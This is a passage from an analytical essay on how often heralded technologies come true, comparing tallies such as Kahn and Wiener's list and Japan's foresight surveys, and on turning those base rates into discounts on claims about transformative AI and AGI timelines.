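Faster arrival doesn't guarantee faster or deeper use. Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (2013) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon a technology arrives but falling behind in how far it eventually spreads. But Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* found that once a technology exists, countries' levels of use converge, three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. Both findings can hold, because countries can draw closer on each technology while ending up further apart on newer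 technologies than they did on older ones.

### What Japanese experts expect

Since 2005, the organizers of Japan's surveys have asked both when a technology will work and when society will use it. The expected gap between the two depends strongly on the field. In the 2005 survey, almost 20 percent of topics in information and communications had a gap of less than five years. In the life sciences, no topic did, and 70 percent had a gap of ten years or more. The shortest gap was 3.5 years, for a search system that senses the user's interests, and the longest was 16 years, for power stations that run on temperature differences in the ocean.

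Experts in NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010) expected a gap of nearly ten years between technical realization and use for some technologies in medicine, hydrogen and nuclear energy. In the tenth survey the most common gap was five years, but this may be due in large part to rounding. In the first round, about two thirds of the median dates for technical realization were exactly 2020 or 2025, and people who think in steps of five years will often put use five years after realization.

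These gaps are much shorter than electricity's 40 years, but they mostly measure something else. In the 2005 survey, the second date was when people could use the technology in products and services. A product can be on sale long before most people own it. The later surveys were less clear because their definitions covered both availability and wide use.

The expected gaps also don't help when the technology itself is late. A forecast that a cancer drug will reach patients nine years after it is developed gives no date until someone develops the drug.

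### Counting the technologies that are still open

Some heralded technologies may yet arrive. Statisticians call such cases censored and handle them with a *survival curve*, which shows the share of technologies that still haven't arrived after a given number of years. Each technology counts for as long as it has been observed, then drops out of the calculation.

Suppose someone in 2025 checks three hypothetical lists of 100 topics each, published in 1985, 1995 and 2005. The topics on the oldest list have had 40 years to come true, those on the middle list 30 and those on the newest 20.

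| Years after publication | Topics open at the start | Realized during the decade | Share of open topics realized | Share still unrealized at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 300 | 60 | 20% | 80% |
| 10–20 | 240 | 60 | 25% | 60% |
| 20–30 | 120 | 30 | 25% | 45% |
| 30–40 | 45 | 9 | 20% | 36% |

After 20 years, 180 topics are still unrealized. The 60 from the 2005 list then drop out of the count because their third-decade outcomes are not yet known, which leaves 120. A quarter of these arrive in the third decade. The last column multiplies together the shares that stayed unrealized in each period, so it falls from 60 percent after 20 years to 45 percent after 30 (0.60 × 0.75) and 36 percent after 40.

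The share of topics realized within 40 years is therefore 64 percent. A raw count of all three lists in 2025 gives 53 percent (159 of 300), because topics still open on the newer lists are counted as failures. A count of each list at 20 years gives 40 percent.

Even the survival curve doesn't give the final rate. The rate would stay at 64 percent if no more topics arrived, but nearly all the open topics would eventually come true if a fifth of those still open arrived in each later decade. We can only learn which is closer to the truth by waiting longer or by knowing more about the particular technologies.

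The method also assumes that topics on newer lists will come true at the same pace as those on older ones. In Japan's surveys, they did not. After about 18 years, 28 percent of the 1971 topics had come fully true, compared with 10 percent of the 1992 topics after 17 years. At the end of 2009, the figures were 35 percent for the 1971 list and 10 percent for the 1992 list. Someone who treated these as points on one curve would wrongly conclude that most successes come after the first 17 years.

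Following one list over time is safer. On the 1971 list, at least, most topics that had not come fully true by 1989 still had not by 2009. Of the 72 percent that fell short in 1989, about a tenth came fully true in the next 20 years (7 ÷ 72). The 1989 tally therefore missed a fifth of the full successes that the panels counted in 2009. NISTEP's rule that a "realized" grade could never be withdrawn may have inflated the later figure slightly.

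## Why do the tallies disagree, and can they be combined?

The main tallies of heralded technologies give rates from 10 to 81 percent.

| List | Entries | Years ahead | What counted as success | Judge | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | 100 | 33 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | Eight outside experts | 45% |
| *The Futurist*, 1967 | 34 | Varied | Right by 1997 | The magazine's editor | 68% |
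| Growth markets, 1960s and 1970s | About 90 | Varied | The market grew fast | Two business scholars | About 50% |
| Japan's surveys, 1971–1992 | 4,320 | Up to about 30 | Had happened about 20 years later | The organizers' panels | 18% fully, 71% at least partly |
| Playboy, 1980 | 80 | 10 | Had arrived about 20 years later | An essayist | 49% |
| Military forecasts, 1991–2000 | 81 | 20–29, mostly | A tested system by 2020 | Ten US Army scientists | About 70% fully, 81% at least half |
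| Tauri Group, first round | About 300 | 1–20 | Within 30% of the horizon | Consultants | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Tauri Group, third round | 435 | 10 or more | Within 30%, or the stated range | Consultants | 34% at ten years, 36% beyond 20 |
| MIT Technology Review, 2001–2005 | 40 | No deadline | Market above $10 billion in 2014 | A technology economist | 10% |
| Gartner's charts | Not stated | No common deadline | A slump, then wide use | The Economist | About 20% |

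Much of the variation in success rates arises because the tallies define success differently, and a $10 billion market is far harder to achieve than a tested prototype. But two tallies with the same definition could still produce very different rates, depending on what was on the list, how forecasters worded the entries and who graded them.

### Wording and judges

Vague wording usually raises the success rate, because a judge looking for some sense in which a forecast came true can often find one. Counting partial successes raises Japan's rate from 18 to 71 percent, and some of those successes depend on vague wording.

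A scorer can drop vague forecasts instead, but the rate then describes only forecasts clear enough to check. New Space Economy calls this a screening effect and gives "robotics will become more important" as an example of a forecast it would exclude. It's hard to say whether this raises or lowers the rate. Precise forecasts fail more easily, but forecasters may be precise mainly about things they know well.

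Giving partial credit can change the success rate considerably, even for forecasts written to be graded. The State of AI Report, an investor's annual review of the field, ends each edition with predictions for the following year, which its publishers later grade. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48 percent if only hits count, or 57 percent with half credit for the partly right predictions. The 2025 edition had two hits and five partial successes out of ten, so half credit raises its rate from 20 to 45 percent.

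People tend to be generous when they grade their own side's forecasts, which also raises the rate. *The Futurist*'s 68 percent may be an example. Self-grading is still common. An IEEE Computer Society committee gives technologies letter grades each January and meets again later in the year to score its own predictions, according to its *Technology Predictions Scorecard* (2024).

The judging of the military forecasts involved a milder conflict of interest. All ten judges were civilian employees of the US Army, and one of the five sources was an Army study group, though it supplied only 14 of the statements.

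Some forecasters grade their own predictions strictly. The State of AI Report gave itself only partial credit for a forecast about opposition to data centers. The opposition had become a campaign issue, but the report had also predicted that it would affect the 2026 election results.

The worst case is a forecaster who never grades a whole list of predictions. Luu observes that poor predictors often pick out a few predictions that were accurate, or sounded vaguely accurate, and use them to promote their next ones. Nobody can correct such a record for lenient grading, because it leaves out the misses.

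### Easy, repeated and missing entries

Forecasters can raise their hit rate by listing technologies that are already advancing, as Kahn and Wiener did with lasers. The State of AI Report says it mostly predicts unlikely events, such as the collapse of a specific acquisition within twelve months. It points out that predicting nothing unusual would score well but be uninformative. If that description is fair, the report's 48 percent hit rate could reflect more skill than the military forecasters' 70 percent. Settling this would require outsiders' estimates, made at the time, of how likely each prediction was, and most lists lack them.

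Counting the same technology repeatedly can raise or lower the rate. In Japan's surveys it probably lowers the rate, because organizers tend to ask again about topics that haven't come true, such as preventing the spread of cancer. In MIT Technology Review's lists it could raise the rate, because language technology returned several times under new names and eventually succeeded. Kott and Perconti tried to avoid the problem by merging similar statements, which reduced the 95 from their five sources to 81. Either way, repetition makes the sample look larger than it is.

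Missed technologies don't affect the hit rate. Suppose a magazine names ten technologies and seven succeed, but 20 important technologies emerge in the period. Its hit rate is 70 percent, but it named only 35 percent of the important technologies. Kott and Perconti consider not counting missed technologies perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, because failing to foresee a weapon can harm a country as much as expecting one that never arrives.

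A hit rate can show how often a technology succeeds once somebody has heralded it. Leaving out technologies that were hardly heralded, such as the shipping container, doesn't bias that estimate, but it does make the hit rate a poor measure of foresight.

Different lists probably also miss the same things. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) says that many lists of disruptive technologies came from workshops or surveys largely limited to experts from Western, English-speaking countries, most of them over 40. Ten such lists are much less informative than ten lists from people with different backgrounds.

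### Lists that change what happens

A list that attracts money to its entries, as Japan's did for the fax machine, raises its own hit rate. But people seeking money also have reason to promise too much, which lowers the hit rate. New Space Economy notes that companies publish market forecasts partly to support fundraising, and government agencies publish roadmaps partly to align budgets. Both effects can be present in a single list, and nobody has separated them in any of these tallies.

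Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. Vanston, in *Better forecasts*, argues that the best forecasts often never come true because decision makers act to stop an unfavorable outcome. This applies to warnings, such as the forecast by some of RAND's experts that automation would cause social upheaval. Most entries on technology lists are promises, so funding probably raises their success rate more often than preventive action lowers it.

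### Why adding the entries together misleads

Pooling the tallies gives a figure that looks more precise than it is. Five of them measure roughly the same thing, the share of forecasts that had come fully true by the time of grading. Their rates are 18 percent for Japan, 45 for Kahn and Wiener, 49 for Playboy, 68 for *The Futurist* and about 70 for the military forecasts. About 20 percent of their 4,615 combined entries came true, and the usual formula for sampling error gives a margin of about one percentage point either way.

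The pooled rate's precision is misleading because Japan supplies 94 percent of the entries. The pooled rate is therefore close to Japan's, and the other four lists hardly affect it. Simply counting Japan's partial successes as successes raises the pooled rate to about 70 percent.

The formula also treats every entry as a separate test, but entries on one list have the same authors, judges and period. If a panel judges partial success generously, it does so for hundreds of topics. One mistaken assumption, such as Kahn and Wiener's about growth, can likewise make many entries wrong. We would learn more about Japan's surveys by adding another thousand Japanese topics, but almost nothing about how the next list will do.

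### A model with two levels

A better approach is to give each list its own underlying rate and to treat those rates as draws from a wider distribution. At the lower level, chance decides how many of a list's entries succeed, given the list's rate. At the upper level, the lists themselves differ. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model. In its simplest form, the likely range for a new list's rate is

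*m* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*)

Here *m* is the average of the known lists' rates, *s* is their standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical list's rate is from the average) and *k* is the number of lists. The multiplier *t* depends on *k* and on how confident we want to be.

The rates from the five lists average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 21 points. A range of 15 to 85 percent has an 80 percent chance of containing the new list's rate (50 ± 1.53 × 21.1 × √1.2, where 1.53 is the value of *t*). A 95 percent range would extend below 0 and above 100, so it would include every possible rate.

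Larger lists wouldn't help much, because chance within lists accounts for only about 7 percent of the variance (the square of *s*). More lists would help a little, but even with an unlimited number, the 80 percent range would still be 23 to 77 if the lists kept differing as much as these do.

For a single technology on a new list, the best estimate under this model is simply the average, 50 percent. The width of the range determines how quickly we should abandon that estimate once we learn something about the list. In a standard version of the model, the five old lists together carry about as much weight as five graded entries from the new one:

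estimate = (2.5 + hits so far) ÷ (5 + entries graded so far)

If the first five entries graded on the new list have all failed, the estimated chance that the next one succeeds falls from 50 to 25 percent. Someone relying on the pooled sample of 4,615 entries would hardly change their estimate.

The five lists aren't a fair sample of all lists, although the model treats them as one. Two date from 1967, and all five are lists that someone found interesting enough to score. The true range may therefore be even wider.

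One series suggests that much of the difference between lists comes from who writes and grades them. The State of AI Report's eight graded lists, all with a one-year deadline, have full-success rates between 20 and 67 percent. Each list has only six to ten predictions, so if all eight had the same underlying rate, chance would produce at least this much variation more than half the time. No difference is therefore detectable between these lists from the same publisher, though a moderate one could go undetected in lists this short.

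### Regrading with language models

If one judge regraded all the old lists under one rule, some of the disagreement between the tallies should disappear. Until recently, that would have taken too much work. According to Spicer, the Arb study of three science fiction writers took about eight person-weeks, including five to collect the predictions.

Language models have made the grading itself cheap. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, Karpathy (2025) had a model review 930 articles and their comment threads from December 2015 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The model summarized what had happened since and graded the commenters on their foresight. The grading took about an hour and cost about $58. At the same price per item, regrading all 4,320 Japanese topics would cost about $270.

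Karpathy didn't check the grades against human judgments. He also graded people rather than predictions, so his exercise gives no hit rate.

Spicer's pilot did include a comparison with people, and it exposed a problem with identifying the predictions to grade. One model found from 6 to 17 predictions in the same newspaper article on different runs, and even a stronger model found from 12 to 17. A hit rate needs a fixed number of entries, so a scorer would have to settle the list before grading it. This is easier for Japan's surveys, where the topics are already separate, than for a book or an article.

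Vague wording is a problem for these judges too. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested models that read a field's papers up to a cutoff date and proposed up to five research ideas. Another model then judged whether later papers had pursued those ideas, across 52 topics and 624 forecasting rounds. Under the main judge, the Qwen2.5 models outscored GPT-4.1, but the newer Qwen3.5 scored below it. Li and colleagues also had the forecasts assessed without reference to the outcomes, and Qwen2.5's were broader. They couldn't determine how much of its advantage came from that breadth, and they caution against treating a "realized" idea as a precise prediction.

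Nobody seems to have used a language model to regrade one of the large old technology lists and compared the results with the original grades. Japan's partial successes would be a good place to start, because a model could separate the near misses from the loosely worded topics. The model would probably make mistakes, and if it graded every list too leniently, the lists would agree on a success rate that was too high. People would still need to check a sample of the grades.

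### Whether each field needs its own rate

One objection to any combined rate is that fields differ too much for a single figure to describe them, as computing and the other fields did in Kahn and Wiener's list. If half of a new list had an 80 percent rate and the other half a 40 percent rate, the 60 percent average would describe neither half. The average would also depend on how many technologies the list-maker chose from each field.

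A rate for each field is still a base rate, just with a smaller reference class. The two-level model can treat fields the way it treats lists, so that the estimate for a field with many graded entries depends mostly on that field's own record, while the estimate for a field with few stays closer to the average across fields.

In a parallel case, Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied 53 technologies whose costs tended to fall exponentially, each at its own rate. They modeled each cost as a random walk with drift, meaning a steady trend plus random shocks, and compared forecasts made from past data with what happened next. Once adjusted for the technology and the time horizon, the forecast errors followed approximately the same distribution. Data from very different technologies can therefore be combined to estimate how wrong a forecast for another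 one is likely to be.

The parallel is incomplete, because studying a technology's costs this way requires a history of prices, which fusion power and human hibernation don't have. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* reviews later research in this line. That research also relies on curves of measured performance, so we can't use it to estimate the share of heralded technologies that never arrive.

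The reply is right in principle, but only the division between information technology and physical technology recurs in several of the tallies. Finer rankings depend too much on the scoring rule, as Japan's environmental topics showed.

### Ranges for arrival, adoption and transformation

The three outcomes need separate ranges.

| Outcome | Rough range | Time allowed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 20–70% | 20–35 years | Counts from several lists |
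| Adoption, if already demonstrated | 20–50% | 10–25 years | A few counts, partly judgment |
| Transformation, single entry | 1–8% | About 60 years | Judgment, from one list |
| Transformation, whole field | 11% or 22% | About 60 years | Judgment, from nine fields |

The range for arrival is close to the spread of the five lists in the model and narrower than the model's range for a new list. The lower end of the arrival range comes from Japan and is probably too low, because about a quarter of the Japanese topics required a technology to spread as well as to exist. A much larger share of technologies arrive from lists that include only those already demonstrated. For example, nine of the ten on MIT Technology Review's first list arrived.

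The range for adoption comes from the business press's growth markets, at about 50 percent, and two short annual lists with rates between 20 and 50 percent. Gartner's charts are consistent with any rate from 20 to 70 percent. TechCast, a forecasting project, predicts when technologies will reach 30 percent adoption in industrialized countries, but the result Kott and Perconti quote from it is the average error in years. The share of technologies that reached 30 percent might have settled the adoption rate.

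The adoption rate must be lower for technologies that nobody has built yet, because they have to be built first. Multiplying the two ranges gives a range of 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2) to 35 percent (0.7 × 0.5).

The figures for transformation are the least reliable. Two to four of Kahn and Wiener's 100 entries had transformed society by 2026, based on grades that other people could dispute. Even if the right number is exactly three, sampling error alone gives a range of about 1 to 8 percent. One transformative field out of nine is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to nearly 50 percent, so the percentage for whole fields means little.

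## How is a base rate turned into a discount on claims about transformative AI?

A *discount* is the reduction someone makes to a claimed probability, size or speed because similar claims fell short in the past. The tallies suggest that claims about AI need a discount, but they don't show how to apply it. In March 2025, for example, the AI company Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's definition, under which such systems would at least match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. This is a claim about when the systems will arrive, but people who repeat it often also mean that the systems will come into wide use and change society.

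### One claim, three probabilities

Suppose someone claims in 2026 that AI able to do any office job will exist by 2050, that most firms will use it by the late 2060s, and that by the 2080s it will have changed society as much as electricity did. The probability of the whole claim is

P(arrives) × P(widely adopted, if it arrives) × P(transforms society, if widely adopted)

Each of the three needs its own base rate. The middle of the range is 45 percent for arrival and 35 percent for the adoption of a demonstrated technology. No tally gives the third rate directly, but Kahn and Wiener's list allows an estimate. About three of its 100 entries had transformed society by 2026. If 35 percent of the 45 that arrived came into wide use, about 16 did, so the third rate is about three in 16, or 19 percent.

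| Stage | Chance, given the stage before | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival by 2050 | 45% | 45% |
| Wide use by the late 2060s | 35% | 16% |
| Transformation by the 2080s | 19% | 3% |

The answer had to be 3 percent because the 19 percent was calculated from the same list. Splitting the claim lets us replace each figure as we learn more. The chance of transformation rises to 7 percent (0.35 × 0.19) once the technology exists, and to 19 percent once most firms use it.

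These rates describe an average technology, and the AI in the claim may not be average. If it could do any office job for less than a person costs, most firms would probably want it and its effects would probably be large, so the second and third figures should be much higher. The first figure should be lower, because such a system is harder to build than one that is merely impressive. With invented chances of 10, 90 and 60 percent, the product is about 5 percent. Lowering the first figure to 10 percent but keeping the average rates for the other two would give 0.7 percent.

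Transformative AI usually means AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. None of the 45 technologies that arrived from Kahn and Wiener's list had an effect that large. Zero out of 45 is compatible with any rate up to about 6 percent, so the tallies can set a loose upper bound on the probability of such an effect but can't estimate it.

Adding more stages doesn't necessarily improve the estimate. Eight stages with an 80 percent chance each give 17 percent, and a sceptic can always lower the figure by adding another. The stages also tend to succeed together. For example, cheap computing helps people both build a system and sell it. And if there are several ways to reach the same result, a chain that follows only one of them gives too low a figure.

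### Starting from the base rate

The most direct way to discount a claim is to begin with the base rate and ignore how confident the claimant sounds. Evidence about the particular technology then raises or lowers the figure. The strength of the evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

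A base rate of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false changes the odds to 5 to 9, which is a probability of 36 percent (5 ÷ 14).

Suppose that of 100 claims like this one, 10 are true and 90 are false, and that the evidence turns up for half of the true claims and a tenth of the false ones. Five true claims and nine false ones then have the evidence, so a claim that has it has a 5 in 14 chance of being true.

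To estimate a likelihood ratio, we need to know how often the evidence also appeared for technologies that failed, and people seldom collect that data. Enthusiasm among experts, for example, has a likelihood ratio close to one, because the base rate comes from lists that enthusiastic experts wrote, so the failures had it too. Large sales are probably better evidence, though nobody seems to have counted how much more often they preceded a transformation than a disappointment. Any likelihood ratio used for AI is therefore largely a judgment.

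The base rate matters as much as the evidence. With the same likelihood ratio of five, a base rate of 1 percent gives a probability of 5 percent, 3 percent gives 13 percent, and 8 percent gives 30 percent.

### Correcting the claimant's confidence

Someone who doubts that any past technology resembles AI can start from the claimant's own probability and correct it for past overconfidence. On Muehlhauser's preferred reading, Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 of their 100 innovations to arrive, and 45 did. The middle of their range, 92.5 percent, is equivalent to odds of 12.3 to 1, about 15 times the odds of 0.82 to 1 implied by the 45 percent that arrived. If today's claimants are equally overconfident, dividing their odds by 15 corrects a claimed 90 percent (9 to 1) to 37 percent (0.6 to 1).

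The factor of fifteen depends on that reading. If Kahn and Wiener expected 59 to 86 successes, as the milder reading implies, the same 90 percent falls to between 55 and 84 percent. Discounting for ordinary overconfidence on general-knowledge questions would reduce it to between 70 and 80 percent.

The correction fails for modest claims. Suppose a researcher gives a 10 percent chance that AI will transform society by 2040. Dividing her odds by 15 lowers that to 0.7 percent. But she also gives a 90 percent chance that it won't, and the same rule lowers that to 37 percent, so the two probabilities add up to 38 percent instead of 100.

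However, the factor comes only from very confident predictions. Overconfident people tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 100%, so some of their low estimates should be raised. To correct the whole range, we would need to know how their less confident predictions turned out. Kahn and Wiener's second list, of roughly even bets, could have shown this, but Albright's panel rated the main list.

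Suppose, purely for illustration, that a quarter of the even bets had come true. We could then fit a line through two points:

ln(corrected odds) = −1.10 + 0.36 × ln(claimed odds)

| Claimed probability | Odds cut fifteenfold | Line through two points |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 87% | 63% |
| 90% | 37% | 42% |
| 50% | 6% | 25% |
| 20% | 2% | 17% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 13% |

The two columns nearly match at 90 percent, which is close to where the data are, but differ widely elsewhere. The second column leaves a modest claim almost unchanged, which seems much more sensible, but it depends on an invented figure.

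A correction should also fit the subject of the claim. In December 2024, the blog Planned Obsolescence published predictions about AI for the end of 2025. They were somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores (results on standard tests of AI systems) and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. A discount based on the benchmark forecasts would have made the revenue forecasts less accurate.

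Recent records of AI predictions are hard to use for another reason. The State of AI Report's 48 percent hit rate suggests overconfidence only if its publishers expected most of the predictions to come true.

### Moving the date

Many technologies succeed later than predicted, so another correction pushes back the forecast date without changing the probability of eventual success. British officials routinely make this kind of correction when planning projects. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guide to judging spending proposals, requires them to lengthen a project's expected duration at the outset. They should base the adjustment on how far off their organization's past forecasts for similar projects were.

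The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, applied a similar correction to its own forecast. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over all coding and then progress to superintelligence during 2027. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes the method. The forecaster writes a detailed scenario, later measures how fast events are moving compared with it, and speeds up or slows down the rest of the scenario to match.

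The group found that its quantitative measures had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the 24 months from the start of 2025 to the start of 2027 become 37 (24 ÷ 0.65), and the 36 months to the end of 2027 become 55. This agrees with the group's own result of a transition between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

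The 65 percent is an average of very different results. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was at 66 percent of the pace shown in the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error, and progress was at 104 percent of the pace shown by the corrected, less steep curve.

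The projected dates also depend on how the group combined the results. The median of the 15 individual predictions gives a pace of 84 percent, at which the transition would run from about mid-2027 to mid-2028. The group preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. That's a reasonable choice, but it moves the end of the transition by about a year.

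A pace measured once may not last. The group's expected dates moved later during 2025, but *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that they had since moved slightly earlier. If the group had kept pushing its dates later because the last correction went that way, it would have moved them in the wrong direction.

This correction works only for a technology that is making measurable progress. Over 33 years of Japan's surveys, the expected wait for a way to stop cancer from spreading fell only from 16 years to 13. At that pace, the original 16 years would stretch to 176, which is not a credible forecast. A long enough delay should also reduce our confidence that the technology will arrive at all.

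### Davidson's rule for years of failure

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a study for Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. One of its main questions was how much a delay should reduce our confidence. Its figures don't cover whether society would adopt AGI or be transformed by it.

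Davidson wanted a *prior*, meaning a probability to start from before considering evidence about what AI systems can do. So he imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and heard each year only how much effort people were putting into AI and whether they had built AGI.

The simplest rule for this situation comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has failed to happen in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives his result as a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that the sun won't rise tomorrow, based on about 5,000 years of daily sunrises.

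After 64 years of failure up to 2020, the rule gave AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in the following year and a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2036. Davidson thought this far too high, because the rule starts from a 50 percent chance of success in the first year. Researchers using it in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI within ten years at 91 percent.

He therefore replaced the rule with a more general one:

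chance in the next year = 1 ÷ (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Here 1/*N* is the chance of success in the first year, *n* is the number of failed years, and *v* sets how firmly we hold the initial estimate. Davidson calls *v* the number of virtual successes, as if we had already seen that many. When *v* is high, failures hardly change the estimate. He mostly set *v* to 1, which is also Laplace's value.

With a first-year chance of 1/300, the chance in 2021 is 1 ÷ (300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of failing in every year from 2021 through 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. This simplifies to 363/379, so the chance of success by 2036 is 4.2 percent.

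If we ignored the 64 years of failure, the same calculation would give 5.1 percent, so the failures lower the estimate by less than one percentage point. This result of Davidson's is especially useful because people often argue that AGI must be far away since researchers have tried for so long. Anyone who initially expected the work to take centuries should not be very surprised by 64 years without success. An estimate of 1 percent must come mainly from an initial belief that AGI would be extremely hard.

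### Where the first-year chance comes from

Nearly everything depends on *N*, and Davidson used four reference classes to narrow it down.

| Reference class | What he took from it | Chance in the first year | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | Most |
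| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | If there are ten, fewer than one in two decades should succeed | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most two in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year | About 1/170 | Least |

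He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure, and called all four arguments fairly weak. For example, the 11 technologies in the first class are all successes. He tried to allow for this in the cautious estimate, but he had no count of the failures.

He also measured effort in two other ways. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of the study by a research institute that tracks AI trends, describes a trial as a calendar year, a 1 percent increase in the total years of research, or a 1 percent increase in the most computing power ever used to develop an AI system. Research and computing power were growing fast, so each coming year would contain many of these 1 percent increases. The central estimate for 2036 was 4 percent with calendar years, 8 percent with research and 15 percent with computing power.

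Davidson combined all three and started with a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible. His final estimates were an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 (plausible range 1 to 18 percent) and a 20 percent chance by 2100 (5 to 35 percent). For someone who was sure in 2021 that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2025, the 2036 estimate fell to 4.6 percent.

Davidson hoped that someone would collect ambitious technological predictions from a period such as 1850 to 1920 and count how many had come true. Tallies of later lists are a partial substitute. If 3 percent of listed technologies transform society within about 60 years, the matching first-year chance is about 1 in 1,900, and if 8 percent do, it is about 1 in 700. When each calendar year counts as one trial, those figures imply a 0.8 to 2 percent probability of AGI by 2036. If the right comparison is instead a whole field, with a rate of 11 or 22 percent,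 the first-year chance is about 1 in 490 or 1 in 210. Davidson's figure of 1 in 300 falls between these two. The comparison is rough because the tallies counted transformations on the scale of electricity, while Davidson was estimating when AGI would arrive.

### Objections and later work

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the framework useless because AI research has no clear first trial whose chance of success anyone could sensibly estimate. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection. Under Laplace's rule, switching from yearly to monthly trials raises the chance of AGI in the first ten years from 91 to 99 percent, which is absurd. He avoided the problem by choosing a probability for a long period, such as 25 percent within 100 years, and working back to a single trial, so that the length of a trial makes almost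 no difference. The objection still has some force because someone has to choose the 25 percent.

Another reader, replying to Davidson's summary in *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, argued that the prior should favor earlier dates. If the number of people interested in the timing of AI grows exponentially until someone builds it, a typical member of that group lives only about one doubling time before AI is built. The argument assumes that AI will be built. Interest in a technology can also grow for decades and then collapse, in which case a typical enthusiast would live shortly before the collapse.

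The greatest limitation is that Davidson deliberately left out everything about what AI systems could do, how fast they were improving and how much computing they might need. His 8 percent was a starting point in 2021, and he expected readers to update it.

Davidson later used some of that evidence himself. In 2023 he published a new version of Bio Anchors, a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing power needed for AGI by comparison with the human brain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he added the possibility of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. The essay describes even 2043 as rather late. His 2021 prior had put the median after 2100, so including evidence about the technology brought the date forward by more than half a century.

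### Discounting the same failure twice

The three corrections are alternatives, and combining two of them can count the same failures twice. For example, a sceptic might cut a claimed 90 percent to 37 percent because Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, then multiply by 45 percent because only 45 percent of listed technologies arrive, which gives 17 percent. Both steps rely on the same 55 misses, so either one alone would have been enough.

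HM Treasury handles a similar problem by having officials start with a general allowance for optimism and reduce it as they deal with particular risks. In its *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations*, a £100 million project starts with an allowance of £66 million, for a total cost of £166 million. The officials then find a risk that would cost £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it. The allowance no longer needs to cover that risk, so it falls to £36 million, and the total cost, including the £10 million, falls to £146 million.

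Past technologies often failed because engineers couldn't make them work or because nobody wanted to pay for them. If an AI system already works and has paying customers, the general discount on claims about it should shrink by the share that came from those two causes. The reasons Japan's panels gave for failures are one source for estimating that share.

### Repeated claims and mismatched rates

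Evidence is easy to overcount when many people say the same thing. Three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of five, raise a 10 percent base rate to a probability of 93 percent (odds of 125 to 9). If the second and third only repeat the first, the probability should rise to only 36 percent.

Anthropic's submission to the White House cited an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the source of its forecast dates, so someone who reads both documents has seen one forecast twice. Forecasts from different companies are somewhat more independent, but their staff read the same research and have similar reasons to be optimistic. Sceptics' claims should not count as independent evidence either when they quote one another.

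Another mistake is to use an arrival rate for a claim about transformation. Evidence that is five times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false raises a starting probability of 45 percent, the arrival rate, to 80 percent, but raises one of 3 percent, the transformation rate, to only 13 percent. An advocate can make this mistake by citing Japan's 70 percent arrival rate as a reason to expect an upheaval, and a sceptic can make the opposite mistake by citing the rarity of transformations as a reason to doubt that a system will pass a test.

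Strong evidence can also overcome a low prior. A 3 percent base rate rises to about 50 percent with a likelihood ratio of 32, and to 76 percent with a ratio of 100. Evidence that strong is hard to find for a technology that exists only on a list, but it can build up quickly once the technology is in use. For example, "pervasive business use of computers" might have deserved a 3 percent chance of transforming society in 1967, but by 1990 that estimate was too low.

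A probability that stays low may still be high enough to act on. Engineers routinely build defences against floods that have a 1 percent chance of happening in any given year.

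## Is AI a typical heralded technology?

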